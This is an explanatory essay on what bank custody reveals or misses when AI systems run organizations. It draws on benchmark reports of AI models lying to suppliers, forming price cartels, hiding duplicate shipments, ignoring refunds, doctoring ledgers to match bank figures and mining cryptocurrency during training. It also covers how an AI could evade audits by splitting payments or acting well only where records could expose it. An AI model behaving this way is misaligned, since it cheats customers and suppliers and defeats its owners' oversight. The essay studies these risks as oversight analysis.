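In its last weeks, in May and June 2004, the CPA issued one order requiring open bidding for public contracts and another on budget reports and audits. An international board had chosen KPMG to audit the fund and assess the controls of the bodies that received money from it. SIGIR made no formal recommendations because responsibility for the fund had passed to the Iraqi government. The inspector general was still explaining the audit to Congress two years later, in Bowen's *United States' Involvement in Iraq Reconstruction* (2007). In 2012 SIGIR wrote that the exact amount lost to fraud and waste from the American money spent on rebuilding Iraq, which was separate from the fund, "can never be known".

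### Supplied weapons and how their owners use them

The United States also gives and sells military equipment to other governments, on condition that they use it only for agreed purposes. The law requires the US government to monitor the equipment's use closely enough to give reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients meet this condition. The Department of Defense runs a monitoring program called Golden Sentry.

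GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) examined how US officials checked on US-supplied equipment in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras from 2017 to 2021. For the most sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night vision devices, officials must check every serial number once a year and inspect the storage site. For other equipment, they must observe at least one item each quarter. One official met this requirement with a social media post that showed a US-supplied airplane being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines.

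Defense officials told GAO that the program was designed to verify that recipients still had the equipment and kept it secure, not to verify how they used it. But the program's written guidance listed preventing misuse among its aims.

Even the evidence of possession was patchy. One spreadsheet for Honduras had no record of any checks on 70 night vision devices. A second listed all the required checks as complete, which the department said was probably wrong.

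GAO's main example of misuse came from Guatemala, where the United States had delivered 220 Jeeps for units that fight drug trafficking. In August 2018 the government allegedly used seven of them to intimidate American and international organizations. The Department of Defense concluded that in one case the aim was to intimidate US embassy officials. A count of the Jeeps that day would have found them in the right government's hands. (The Jeeps fell outside Golden Sentry, but officials said that their response would have been the same if the program had covered them.)

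In its reply, the department conceded that its inspectors don't watch equipment in operation and so are "unlikely to observe any misuse", according to a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2022). The department said it relied on recipients' assurances and on reports from outsiders such as journalists. GAO objected that officials hadn't followed up some of those reports, including a 2018 article alleging that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with US-made rifles.

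By June 2026, according to GAO, the department had new rules for investigating misuse of equipment outside the program and for checking its data every quarter. GAO had recommended evaluating whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how equipment is used, but that recommendation remained open, and in December 2025 officials were still arranging a study.

Checks on possession sometimes reveal misuse. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an official who noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the recipient had passed them to an unauthorized unit. By February 2025, the department was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds. It had learned of many through its own monitoring and of another 12 through news and social media.

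In one of these cases, a recipient may have used an aircraft for unauthorized purposes. The State Department, which decides such cases, ruled that there was no violation because the agreement had never clearly defined the permitted uses. It told the embassy to get the terms clarified.

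## What have trials of AI-run businesses shown that a bank balance leaves out?

History D is invented, but researchers have let real AI systems run small businesses and kept the systems' emails, notes and reasoning. The researchers can compare these records with the final bank balance to see what an owner who received only the balance would have missed.

Much of this work comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. In 2025 it helped Anthropic put its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model in charge of an automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model came close to success but failed in some curious ways. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers safety incidents at seven real vending machines run by AI agents. Models are easier to compare in a simulation, where each one starts from the same position.

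### One simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine from storage and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

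The model's score is only its bank balance at the end of the year, as its instructions specify. The score doesn't count unsold stock or refunds that the model owes but hasn't paid.

### Similar balances and different conduct

In September 2026 the company tested three new models. Each ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed in four "arena" games, with their machines at the same location. The table shows average balances from the solo runs, with three earlier models for comparison. The conduct comes from both kinds of run, as described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

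| Model | Developer | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods that nobody had charged it for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
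| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The two models with clean records had the highest and lowest balances, so an owner could not have identified them by balance. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because Astra beat Sol by $1,087 and Andon Labs gives Astra's average a margin of about the same size, $1,074 either way.

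Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could draw on at that moment) or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes honest mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices. It probably also excludes some real lies, when the true figure was no longer in the context window and the reasoning didn't show intent.

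Two of Opus 5.5's emails show how such a lie works. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower amounts. For example, it listed a can of Coke that had cost about $1.20 at $0.95. It also said the distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

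The bank's records would have shown payments to a new supplier at a lower price, which is the result an owner wants from a good negotiator. On 1,000 cans, the lie would have left an extra $350 in the account.

Some of the other conduct is harder still to see in a bank's records, because it consists of payments that never happened. Suppose a supplier ships 100 cans twice by mistake and sends one bill. An honest customer would report the mistake and send the second box back. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. The bank's record is the same in both cases, with one payment for one bill. A bank can list every payment a business made but not the ones it should have made. (The supplier may still have a claim for the second box, so the business may also have an unrecorded debt.)

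A transaction record shows the refunds a business pays but not the requests it ignores. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that across six arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. An owner with both records would have noticed the difference. An owner with only Opus 5's record might have concluded that customers rarely complained, but in one game Opus 5 had reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails, since there was no clear penalty.

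A low balance can mislead an owner too. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made much less money than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that Opus 4.7 had used, such as lying about having paid refunds. Opus 4.8 was also easier to cheat. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". An owner who chose between the two by their balances would have kept the less honest one. The transaction record would have helped, because a $9,000 payment for a membership stands out in a vending machine's accounts.

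The balances also leave out the cost of running the models. Fees for a simulated year were $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol. If the fees had come out of the vending accounts, Astra's lead over Sol would have shrunk from $1,087 to $381. A real AI-run company's balance could likewise make it look more profitable than it is if its parent or the model's developer paid for the computing.

### Price-fixing from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

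Competitors who agree to keep prices high take more money from their customers, and their deposits look like those of a successful business. Several of the Claude models tested in 2026 made such agreements in the arena.

In February, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel, and that it had steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. In its solo runs, it ended with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

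Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in May, though less often. In one run it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules didn't forbid collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

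In one run, Fable 5 considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", even though it had earlier called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, according to TechRepublic. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later made similar proposals.

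Opus 5.5, tested in September, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5 had behaved very differently, and an owner could not have inferred this change from the balances. Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 when each ran alone, but those runs had no rivals to collude with, so its refusal to collude can't explain the difference.

### Do the models avoid what others can detect?

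Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it. It also refused other actions that seemed to them more benign than the ones it took. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits might depend on how easily others could detect an action rather than how much harm it would do. Outright fraud is easier to flag than a tacit agreement on prices or a small lie in a negotiation.

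Opus 4.8's reasoning partly fits this idea, since before colluding it considered whether anyone would report it. When it refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. In similar refusals, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics and integrity as more important than short-term gains.

Detectability explains Opus 5.5's behavior less well. It refused to collude but invented price histories for its suppliers, even though both kinds of misconduct are hard to detect. Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud might also have a simpler cause. It may have been trained more explicitly against insurance fraud than against dishonest bargaining.

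If the speculation is right even for some models, a clean bank statement from an independent custodian would be weak evidence about their conduct in negotiations. An AI system that can identify which records its owners receive would tend to behave well where those records could expose it and badly elsewhere, so it would keep the statement clean however it negotiated.

### Making the books match the bank

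An owner can compare the bank's figures with the company's books, but this check is weaker when an AI system keeps the books and takes into account that they have to match. In AccountingBench, a test that the accounting software company Penrose published in 2025, models kept a business's books. When the books didn't match the bank's figures, some models used unrelated transactions to make them match.

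Suppose the ledger shows $52,000 and the bank has $50,000 because the model recorded one customer's $2,000 payment twice. The model should delete the duplicate, but it could instead record an unpaid $2,000 bill as paid. The ledger would then show $50,000 and pass the check, but it would overstate sales by $2,000 and show a supplier as paid who is still owed $2,000.

The bank's figure was right all along, and the comparison revealed that something was wrong. But the model could remove the warning without correcting the mistake, so an outside reconciler should also read the entries behind any late correction.

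Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how often current models would do this. But Grok 4.7's policy on duplicate shipments shows that a 2026 model may still leave a known discrepancy uncorrected when it profits from the error. Anyone who read the model's notes could have found that policy.

### Fifteen businesses with real bank accounts

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 77-hour trial, starting on November 30, 2026, in which AI models ran businesses with real customers and US bank accounts. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models chose their own business ideas, built websites and bought advertising. They had debit cards and could take card payments. The rules barred them from soliciting strangers and required delivery within 24 hours.

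| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Conduct that a bank statement would not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | Turned away paying customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | Twice entered made-up birth dates, promised customers things it did not yet have |

All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, and their bank balances would have shown the owners this whatever the AI systems said. But the total leaves out the cost of the computing, as in the simulation.

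The balances show much less about why the businesses lost money. Astra won with the smallest average loss by spending little and selling nothing. It took the 24-hour rule so literally that it sent customers away, and bank records don't include customers who leave without buying. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) quotes the organizers as saying that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was most profitable, and that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. An owner who found $911 left of the original $1,000 could not tell from the balance alone whether the model had tested the market carefully or given up on it.

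In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the business that lost the least, Exhibit Volume, lost $18 and had no customers. The one that lost the most, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales. It spent about $841 to earn $338, a loss of $503. An owner might reasonably close it, but one who thought the advertising could become cheaper might keep it because it had found people who would pay.

Neon entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which required no payment for the lie to work. Fable 5.2 faced the same kind of question and refused, calling a false date "a false statement about identity". If signing up was free, the bank would have had no record of either answer. Neon's promises, by contrast, could have affected the balance, but only if a customer had paid and later demanded the money back, and Neon made just one sale.

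In another trial, in July 2026, a company gave GPT-5.6 Sol a small iPhone app business, $350 and 24 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the model lied, spammed people and lost $447. The business gained five users and no revenue. The stated balance fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which accounts for less than a quarter of the reported loss.

A bank record can also miss gifts. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole inventory, and it went bankrupt, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. Its bank could have shown payments for stock with few sales to follow, a pattern that would also fit theft, spoiled food or a bad location. The article's main subject is a shop that the same testing company opened in San Francisco, which a visitor found to be losing money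 fast and without customers. (The company also lists a café among its real-world projects.)

### How far do these results carry over to real companies?

A model that recognizes it is in a simulation may lie more freely because nobody gets hurt. Fable 5 used this excuse when considering whether to skip a payment to customers who were "part of the simulation anyway". The rate of lying in Vending-Bench 2 is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in a real company. The trials with real money suggest that models also lie outside simulations, but these trials are too few and too different to give a rate.

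The finding about bank balances depends much less on realism. A false quote that lowers a supplier's price helps the buyer's balance as much as honest bargaining would, whether the company is real or simulated.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave better than usual, which would make the trials too reassuring. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishment the simulation might contain for misconduct. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the research paper behind the benchmark, thought a supplier's bankruptcy was staged, and suspected that the parties it dealt with were fake. The model placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came twelfth. Suspicion can therefore change how a model does business as well as how honest it is.

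*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can yet correct the vending results for it.

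The samples are also small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as large as 9 out of 12 against 4 out of 12 would still occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the evidence of a difference is decent but not strong. Astra's clean record is also limited evidence. A model that lied in one simulated year out of five would get through six years without a lie about 26% of the time. At the usual 95% level, six clean runs are compatible with a model that lies in more than a third of runs. According to the benchmark's leaderboard, its averages cover five runs, which would make the limit slightly looser. However, each run contains thousands of messages, so a model that lied habitually would have had many chances to show it.

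There is also a good argument that the models did only what they were told. They were instructed to maximize the balance, and nothing else counted. In an arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt even included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to a page of notes titled *Andon Labs*. Opus 5 could report problems to a simulated management, but it always got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". An owner who forbade false quotes and answered such reports might well get better behavior. TechRepublic recommends explicit limits of this kind and cites another benchmark in which a plain instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behavior in every model tested.

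But the instruction to maximize the bank balance can't be the whole explanation, since Astra and Sol both had it and only Sol lied. Bottleneck Labs instead told its model to grow the business as much as possible, and that model still lied. Owners may also reward a high balance above all else without meaning to. If they tell an AI system to act honestly but decide each December whether to keep it based on the bank balance, they will tend to keep the systems that produce the highest balances, whether or not those systems were honest.

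## Which kinds of drift would custody catch, and which would it miss?

A custodian can expose drift only if the drift changes something the custodian holds or moves. In the vending machine trials, a bank's records would have shown a $9,000 payment for a worthless membership but not a lie to a supplier. The table applies the same test to ten kinds of drift. It assumes that the custodian is honest and that the principals get both of the custodian's records directly every quarter, read them, and ask no further questions.

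| Kind of drift | Trace in the balance record | Trace in the transaction record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented assets | The asset is missing | No purchase | Caught |
| Removal of assets | Less at the end of the quarter, unless the asset is back by then | A payment or delivery out | Caught late |
| Unauthorized holdings | An unexpected entry, if this custodian holds the asset | A purchase, or a transfer to another institution | Caught if held here, otherwise visible but ambiguous at best |
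| Pledges | Usually none | Usually none until the creditor takes the asset | Missed |
| Hidden debts | None | Sometimes a loan deposit or interest | Mostly missed |
| Purchases at bad prices | Slightly less cash | A genuine payment to a real supplier | Visible but ambiguous |
| Spending on the organization's own growth | Less cash, or no change if income grows too | Rising payments for computing, staff or offices | Visible but ambiguous |
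| Diverted use of assets that never move | None | None, or a higher electricity bill | Missed |
| Deals with other AI-run organizations | None | None, if they swap favors | Missed |
| Faithful pursuit of a poor target | Often a higher balance | Ordinary, authorized payments | Missed |

### Missing, removed and unexpected assets

Custody most easily catches invented assets. One direct question to the bank exposed Parmalat's account as fictitious. If an army reported 300 armored vehicles that it never bought, and another ministry ran the depot, that ministry's staff could find the vehicles missing by counting.

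Invented people are harder to catch, because no custodian holds an organization's staff. If the army pays 300 soldiers who don't exist, the bank sees 300 salaries go to 300 accounts, just as it would if the soldiers were real.

When someone with authority over an account empties it, the principals may not find out until the next statement. If statements are quarterly, that is about six weeks later on average and up to three months. A fund's AI system could also lend out bonds for ten weeks, divert the fee, and have the bonds back by the reporting date. Only the transaction record would show that this had happened.

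Unauthorized holdings are the reverse of invented assets, since the organization has something it shouldn't. Suppose a charity's AI system puts $1 million of grant money into a speculative token. If it buys the token through the custodian, the token appears on the next statement. If it sends the money to an exchange, the statement shows only the payment, and the principals have to ask what the money bought. Some holdings never pass through the custodian. An army might keep captured ammunition off its books, and a count of its official depots would miss it, just as counts of Iraq's declared fuel missed its nuclear program.

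### Payments that might be fine

An overpriced purchase is hard to recognize because the bank's record seldom includes the quantity. A payment of $90,000 to a bearing supplier looks the same whether an air force bought 900 bearings at $100 or 300 at $300.

Spending on the organization's own growth is ambiguous for a different reason. Principals often want growth. Suppose an AI-run benefits agency spends $8 million on its own computing and administration in one year, $12 million the next and $18 million the year after. The bank can calculate from its transaction record that this spending is growing by 50% a year. There may be nothing wrong if the agency's caseload has grown just as fast, but if it has grown by 5%, the agency is probably serving itself. The bank can't tell which is happening because it has no record of the caseload.

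An AI system that sincerely believes it needs the capacity could also make the same payments. Principals who see the trend have good reason to ask questions but little basis for an accusation.

### Drift that leaves the records unchanged

In the table, custody does poorly at catching pledges and hidden debts, partly on the assumption that nobody asks the bank about them. The other three kinds of missed drift might never come to the bank's attention, whatever the principals asked it.

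Diverted use is the simplest kind of drift that custody would miss. Suppose a company owns 1,000 processors and its AI system spends 5% of their time on a project of its own. At a rental price of $2 per processor per hour, that time is worth about $876,000 a year. The processors are still in the building, and no money has left the account. If the processors would otherwise have been idle during that time, the company gets just as much work done.

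Something like this has happened at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that carries out software tasks. During training, the agent used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, although it wasn't prompted to and its tasks didn't require it. Network security monitoring revealed the mining, but a hardware inventory would have missed it because every processor was still in place. The researchers attribute the mining to a side effect of the training method, so the incident is evidence that an AI system can divert equipment, but weaker evidence that it would do so to enrich itself.

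Armed forces can divert equipment just as easily, since most of what they own is meant to be reused rather than used up. Guatemala's government still had its American Jeeps when it allegedly used them for intimidation.

Custodians can miss deals between AI-run organizations that trade favors instead of money. A port's AI system might let one shipping company's vessels unload first, and the shipping company's system might send the port more traffic in return. The port's other customers would lose, but neither organization's bank would have a record of a payment for the favor. Two government agencies could similarly swap data that the law forbids each of them to collect. If the organizations do pay each other, each custodian has only its own client's records, and somebody would have to compare the two sets to see that the payments match.

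An organization that faithfully pursues a poor target may look better than a healthy one. Suppose an air force tells its AI system to maximize the share of aircraft that are ready to fly. The system could cancel training flights, because aircraft that stay in the hangar rarely break down. A custodian would find every aircraft in place and lower spending on fuel and parts, but the pilots would be out of practice. Even a complete record of the system's decisions would show it doing what it was told.

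### What changes when AI runs the organization

Drift that custody catches late does more damage when an AI system moves money quickly. A system that sends out $1,000 every minute would empty a $6 million account in about four days, long before a quarterly statement arrived. A live feed from the bank removes the wait for a statement, but somebody still has to read it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might lose influence without any sudden AI takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI labor to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

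Sampling helps with some of this. Suppose an organization makes 50,000 payments a day and a reader checks 200 of them at random. The reader has only a 0.4% chance of picking out a single improper payment of $500,000. If the system split that sum into 500 payments of $1,000 to escape a reader who checks only large payments, the random sample would have about an 87% chance of including at least one. The principals therefore need to check all the large payments and a random selection of the small ones, and even this works only if the reader can recognize an improper payment.

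Custody also depends on exclusive possession. If a bank holds a bond, nobody else has it, and a theft would leave it missing. Software can be copied without removing the original. A custodian could keep a copy of a company's AI model in a vault and truthfully confirm that it was there on December 31, while a rival was running another copy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can multiply for little more than the cost of computing, which makes such copies unusually valuable. Custody would also miss the copying of a customer list or an army's targeting data.

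Access and influence are even harder for a custodian to count. Suppose an AI-run contractor has administrator rights on a hospital's computers, or a ministry's officials have stopped checking an AI system's advice. Either could be worth more than the money in the organization's bank account. Access at least leaves a list of authorized users, though the system may control that list. Influence consists partly of other people's trust, and an AI system could gain a great deal of influence without spending any money.

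Custody is also weaker evidence if the custodian relies on the same AI model as the organization. In the earlier example, 5% of companies lack the assets they report, and an independent bank wrongly confirms missing assets 2% of the time. Suppose that in one in five of these cases, whatever led the company's system to report assets it lacks also leads the bank's copy of the model to accept the report. The bank's rate of false confirmations then rises to about 22%, and the chance that assets are missing after a confirmation rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

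That one-in-five figure is invented, and the danger depends heavily on what the custodian uses the model for. A bank balance normally comes from a ledger kept by ordinary software, so a shared model would do little harm there unless it could change the ledger or write the reply to the auditor. A shared model would matter more at a warehouse that uses AI to check from photographs whether sealed bags contain nickel. A supplier that had learned to fool the buyer's system would also know how to fool the warehouse's.

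Principals might also have their own AI system review the custodian's reports. Kulveit and colleagues warn that reviewing AI decisions may depend on more AI. If the company, the bank and the reviewer all use the same model, their three approvals could provide little more assurance than one.

### What human fraud suggests

The best available base rates come from fraud by people. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for:

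| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | What custody could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset misappropriation, such as theft and false invoices | 90% | $100,000 | Missing cash, though a false invoice looks like an ordinary payment |
| Corruption, such as bribery and conflicts of interest | 45% | $150,000 | Little, since a bribe to an employee need not pass through the employer's account |
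| Financial statement fraud | 6% | $1,000,000 | Invented assets, but not hidden debts |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 38% of cases involved more than one type. The most common kinds of misappropriation are also hard for a bank to detect. Theft or misuse of assets other than cash occurred in 23% of cases, with a median loss of $75,000. False billing occurred in 21%, with a median loss of $90,000, and typically lasted 14 months before detection.

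Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and banks and other financial institutions supplied 3% of those tips, so their tips exposed only about one fraud in 80. Reconciling accounts, the check that custody supports most directly, exposed another 5%. These figures don't measure deterrence, since a survey can't count thefts that people never attempted because a bank had the money.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they were the first to expose almost a quarter of all the frauds. An AI-run organization would have few employees to report fraud. It would also lack many of the human warning signs. ACFE lists refusing to take vacations as one of these signs, but this wouldn't help detect fraud by an AI system, which never takes vacations.

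The sample has serious limits. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so small frauds are probably underrepresented. It counted only completed investigations that had identified a culprit with reasonable certainty, which excludes undetected frauds. About 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. The survey also excludes frauds that an organization commits against its customers or lenders. The "loss" from financial statement fraud is the size of the misstatement, so overstating cash by $1 million counts as a $1 million loss even if nobody took any money.

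The percentages are therefore shares of investigated cases, not the chance that a particular organization is being defrauded. They may also apply poorly to AI systems. People mostly steal money because they can spend it. An AI system may have less use for a private bank account and more use for computing time, or for a good score from whoever decides whether to keep using it. If so, its misconduct would more often be of the kinds that custody misses.

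### Does custody reduce misconduct or shift it?

Even a good check can have a bad effect on whatever it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed this with a model of an agent who has several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each, and the effort has a personal cost. The principal sees only noisy measures of performance, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and pays

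wage = β + α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂

where β is a fixed sum and each α is the bonus per unit of measured performance. Suppose the cost depends only on the agent's total effort. The agent will then move effort to whichever task pays more for the next hour. If the principal can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and a bonus on the first task draws effort away from the second.

The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should therefore be on the tasks that compete with it. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the principal can measure one task well and the agent would respond to a bonus for it. This requires an agent who does some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the argument over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention factory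 workers who abuse shared machines when paid for each item they make. A custodian who only counted the machines would miss this abuse, because all of them would still be there.

Suppose the AI system at the purchasing company has 100 hours of computing a day to divide between bargaining with suppliers and checking parts for safety. Let *n* hours on either task be worth 10√*n* thousand dollars to the owners. Only the gains from bargaining reach the bank account:

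| Hours on bargaining and on safety | Gain the bank can see | Total gain to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | $71,000 | $141,000 |
| 100 and 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If the owners reward the bank balance, it improves by $29,000 a day and they are $41,000 worse off.

An AI system isn't paid, but training can serve the same purpose as a bonus, and so can the owners' choice of which system to keep. Economists often explain weak bonuses by people's dislike of risky pay, which might not apply to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their analysis doesn't need that assumption.

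Custody doesn't have to come with such a reward. Owners can use a bank to stop theft without judging the system by its account balance. But an agent who can no longer steal might look for something else to do.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with government money. He told a random selection of them that auditors would certainly check the project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads, priced the materials and asked villagers about wages to estimate what each road had cost. Olken counted the gap between this estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money.

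The audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that studies anti-poverty programs. On a typical budget of $8,800, that reduction is about $750 a village.

But the auditors did not check who got the jobs. In the audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Only about 30% of households had a paid worker on the project, so these are large increases. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with nepotism. He notes that officials may instead have hired relatives they trusted to work hard, though relatives also seemed more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

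Even on the worse reading, the villages were probably better off, because a relative who gets a job still has to shovel gravel, while stolen money pays for no work on the project.

Large companies may have made a similar switch after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on US corporate accounts. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that companies managed their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real transactions, such as cutting research for a quarter or offering discounts in December to bring January's sales forward. A bank would confirm all of those transactions.

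This evidence is weaker than Olken's because nobody assigned the law to companies at random. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices of method. They also found that substitution between the two practices weakened after the law, and cautioned against assuming that one always replaces the other.

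Custody is likely to reduce misconduct on balance when the alternatives to stealing money are worth less to the agent. For a human manager they usually are, since few favors are as useful as cash. An AI system that wanted computing time might lose little by being unable to reach the bank account, because it could take the computing directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests a different response, which is to restrict outside activities most tightly when employers have trouble measuring the work they want done. For an AI system whose work is hard to judge, that would mean strict limits on what else it may run on the organization's machines.

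### Drift without theft

Whole societies could drift in the same way as the air force with the idle aircraft. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor. If AI takes over the labor, that need disappears, and people's votes and purchases have less influence.

They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. A government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. No AI system would have to steal, seek power or disobey its instructions for the institutions to move away from what people want. The treasury's balance might well be growing, and its bank could confirm that balance every day without detecting the drift.

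*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, objects to this argument on the grounds that people would still own the capital even if they earned no wages. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, the most convincing versions of the story either depend on AI systems that don't serve their users' interests or end with a few people holding most of the power. The notes give a rough guess that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

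Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that accounts like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down, and that they leave out conflict. He argues that people who see themselves losing influence would organize, which would make several outcomes possible, not only a steady decline. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and culture. Jedlička's criticism is still fair in that they give more attention to why resistance might fail than to how it might succeed.

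Much depends on whether better AI helps people coordinate. In a comment under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's authors doubts that giving everyone a fully loyal AI representative would be enough. Countries in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because the diplomats would also be better at making threats and binding commitments. The author is unsure of this and calls it the main open question.

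Custodians' records of who owns shares and bonds could help test one part of the critics' case. If people keep their influence by owning capital, those records should continue to list people or their funds. But an owner could remain in the records for decades without deciding anything if an AI system chooses the investments, casts the shareholder votes and writes the annual summary.

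## What must be added to custody, and what does each addition cover?

Principals can close the gaps that a custodian leaves by gathering more evidence or changing the rules. More evidence helps them find a hidden pledge or debt after the company has agreed to it. A rule can prevent such an agreement or make it worthless, but only if the rule binds outsiders who may never have heard of it.

### Making the custodian record every pledge

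Principals can search the lien register and ask the bank about pledges. They can also have the contract require the bank to record every pledge it learns of and report each one to them.

European hedge funds, property funds and other funds outside the ordinary retail kind already work under rules like this. Each has a depositary, and the EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, covers even assets that the depositary can't physically hold. Nobody should be able to transfer these assets without the depositary knowing. Many such funds also use a prime broker, a firm that lends to the fund and may hold its assets as collateral. By the end of each business day, the broker must report the previous day's figures to the depositary, including its loans to the fund, the fund's total secured debts to the broker, and any fund assets the broker has used for its own purposes.

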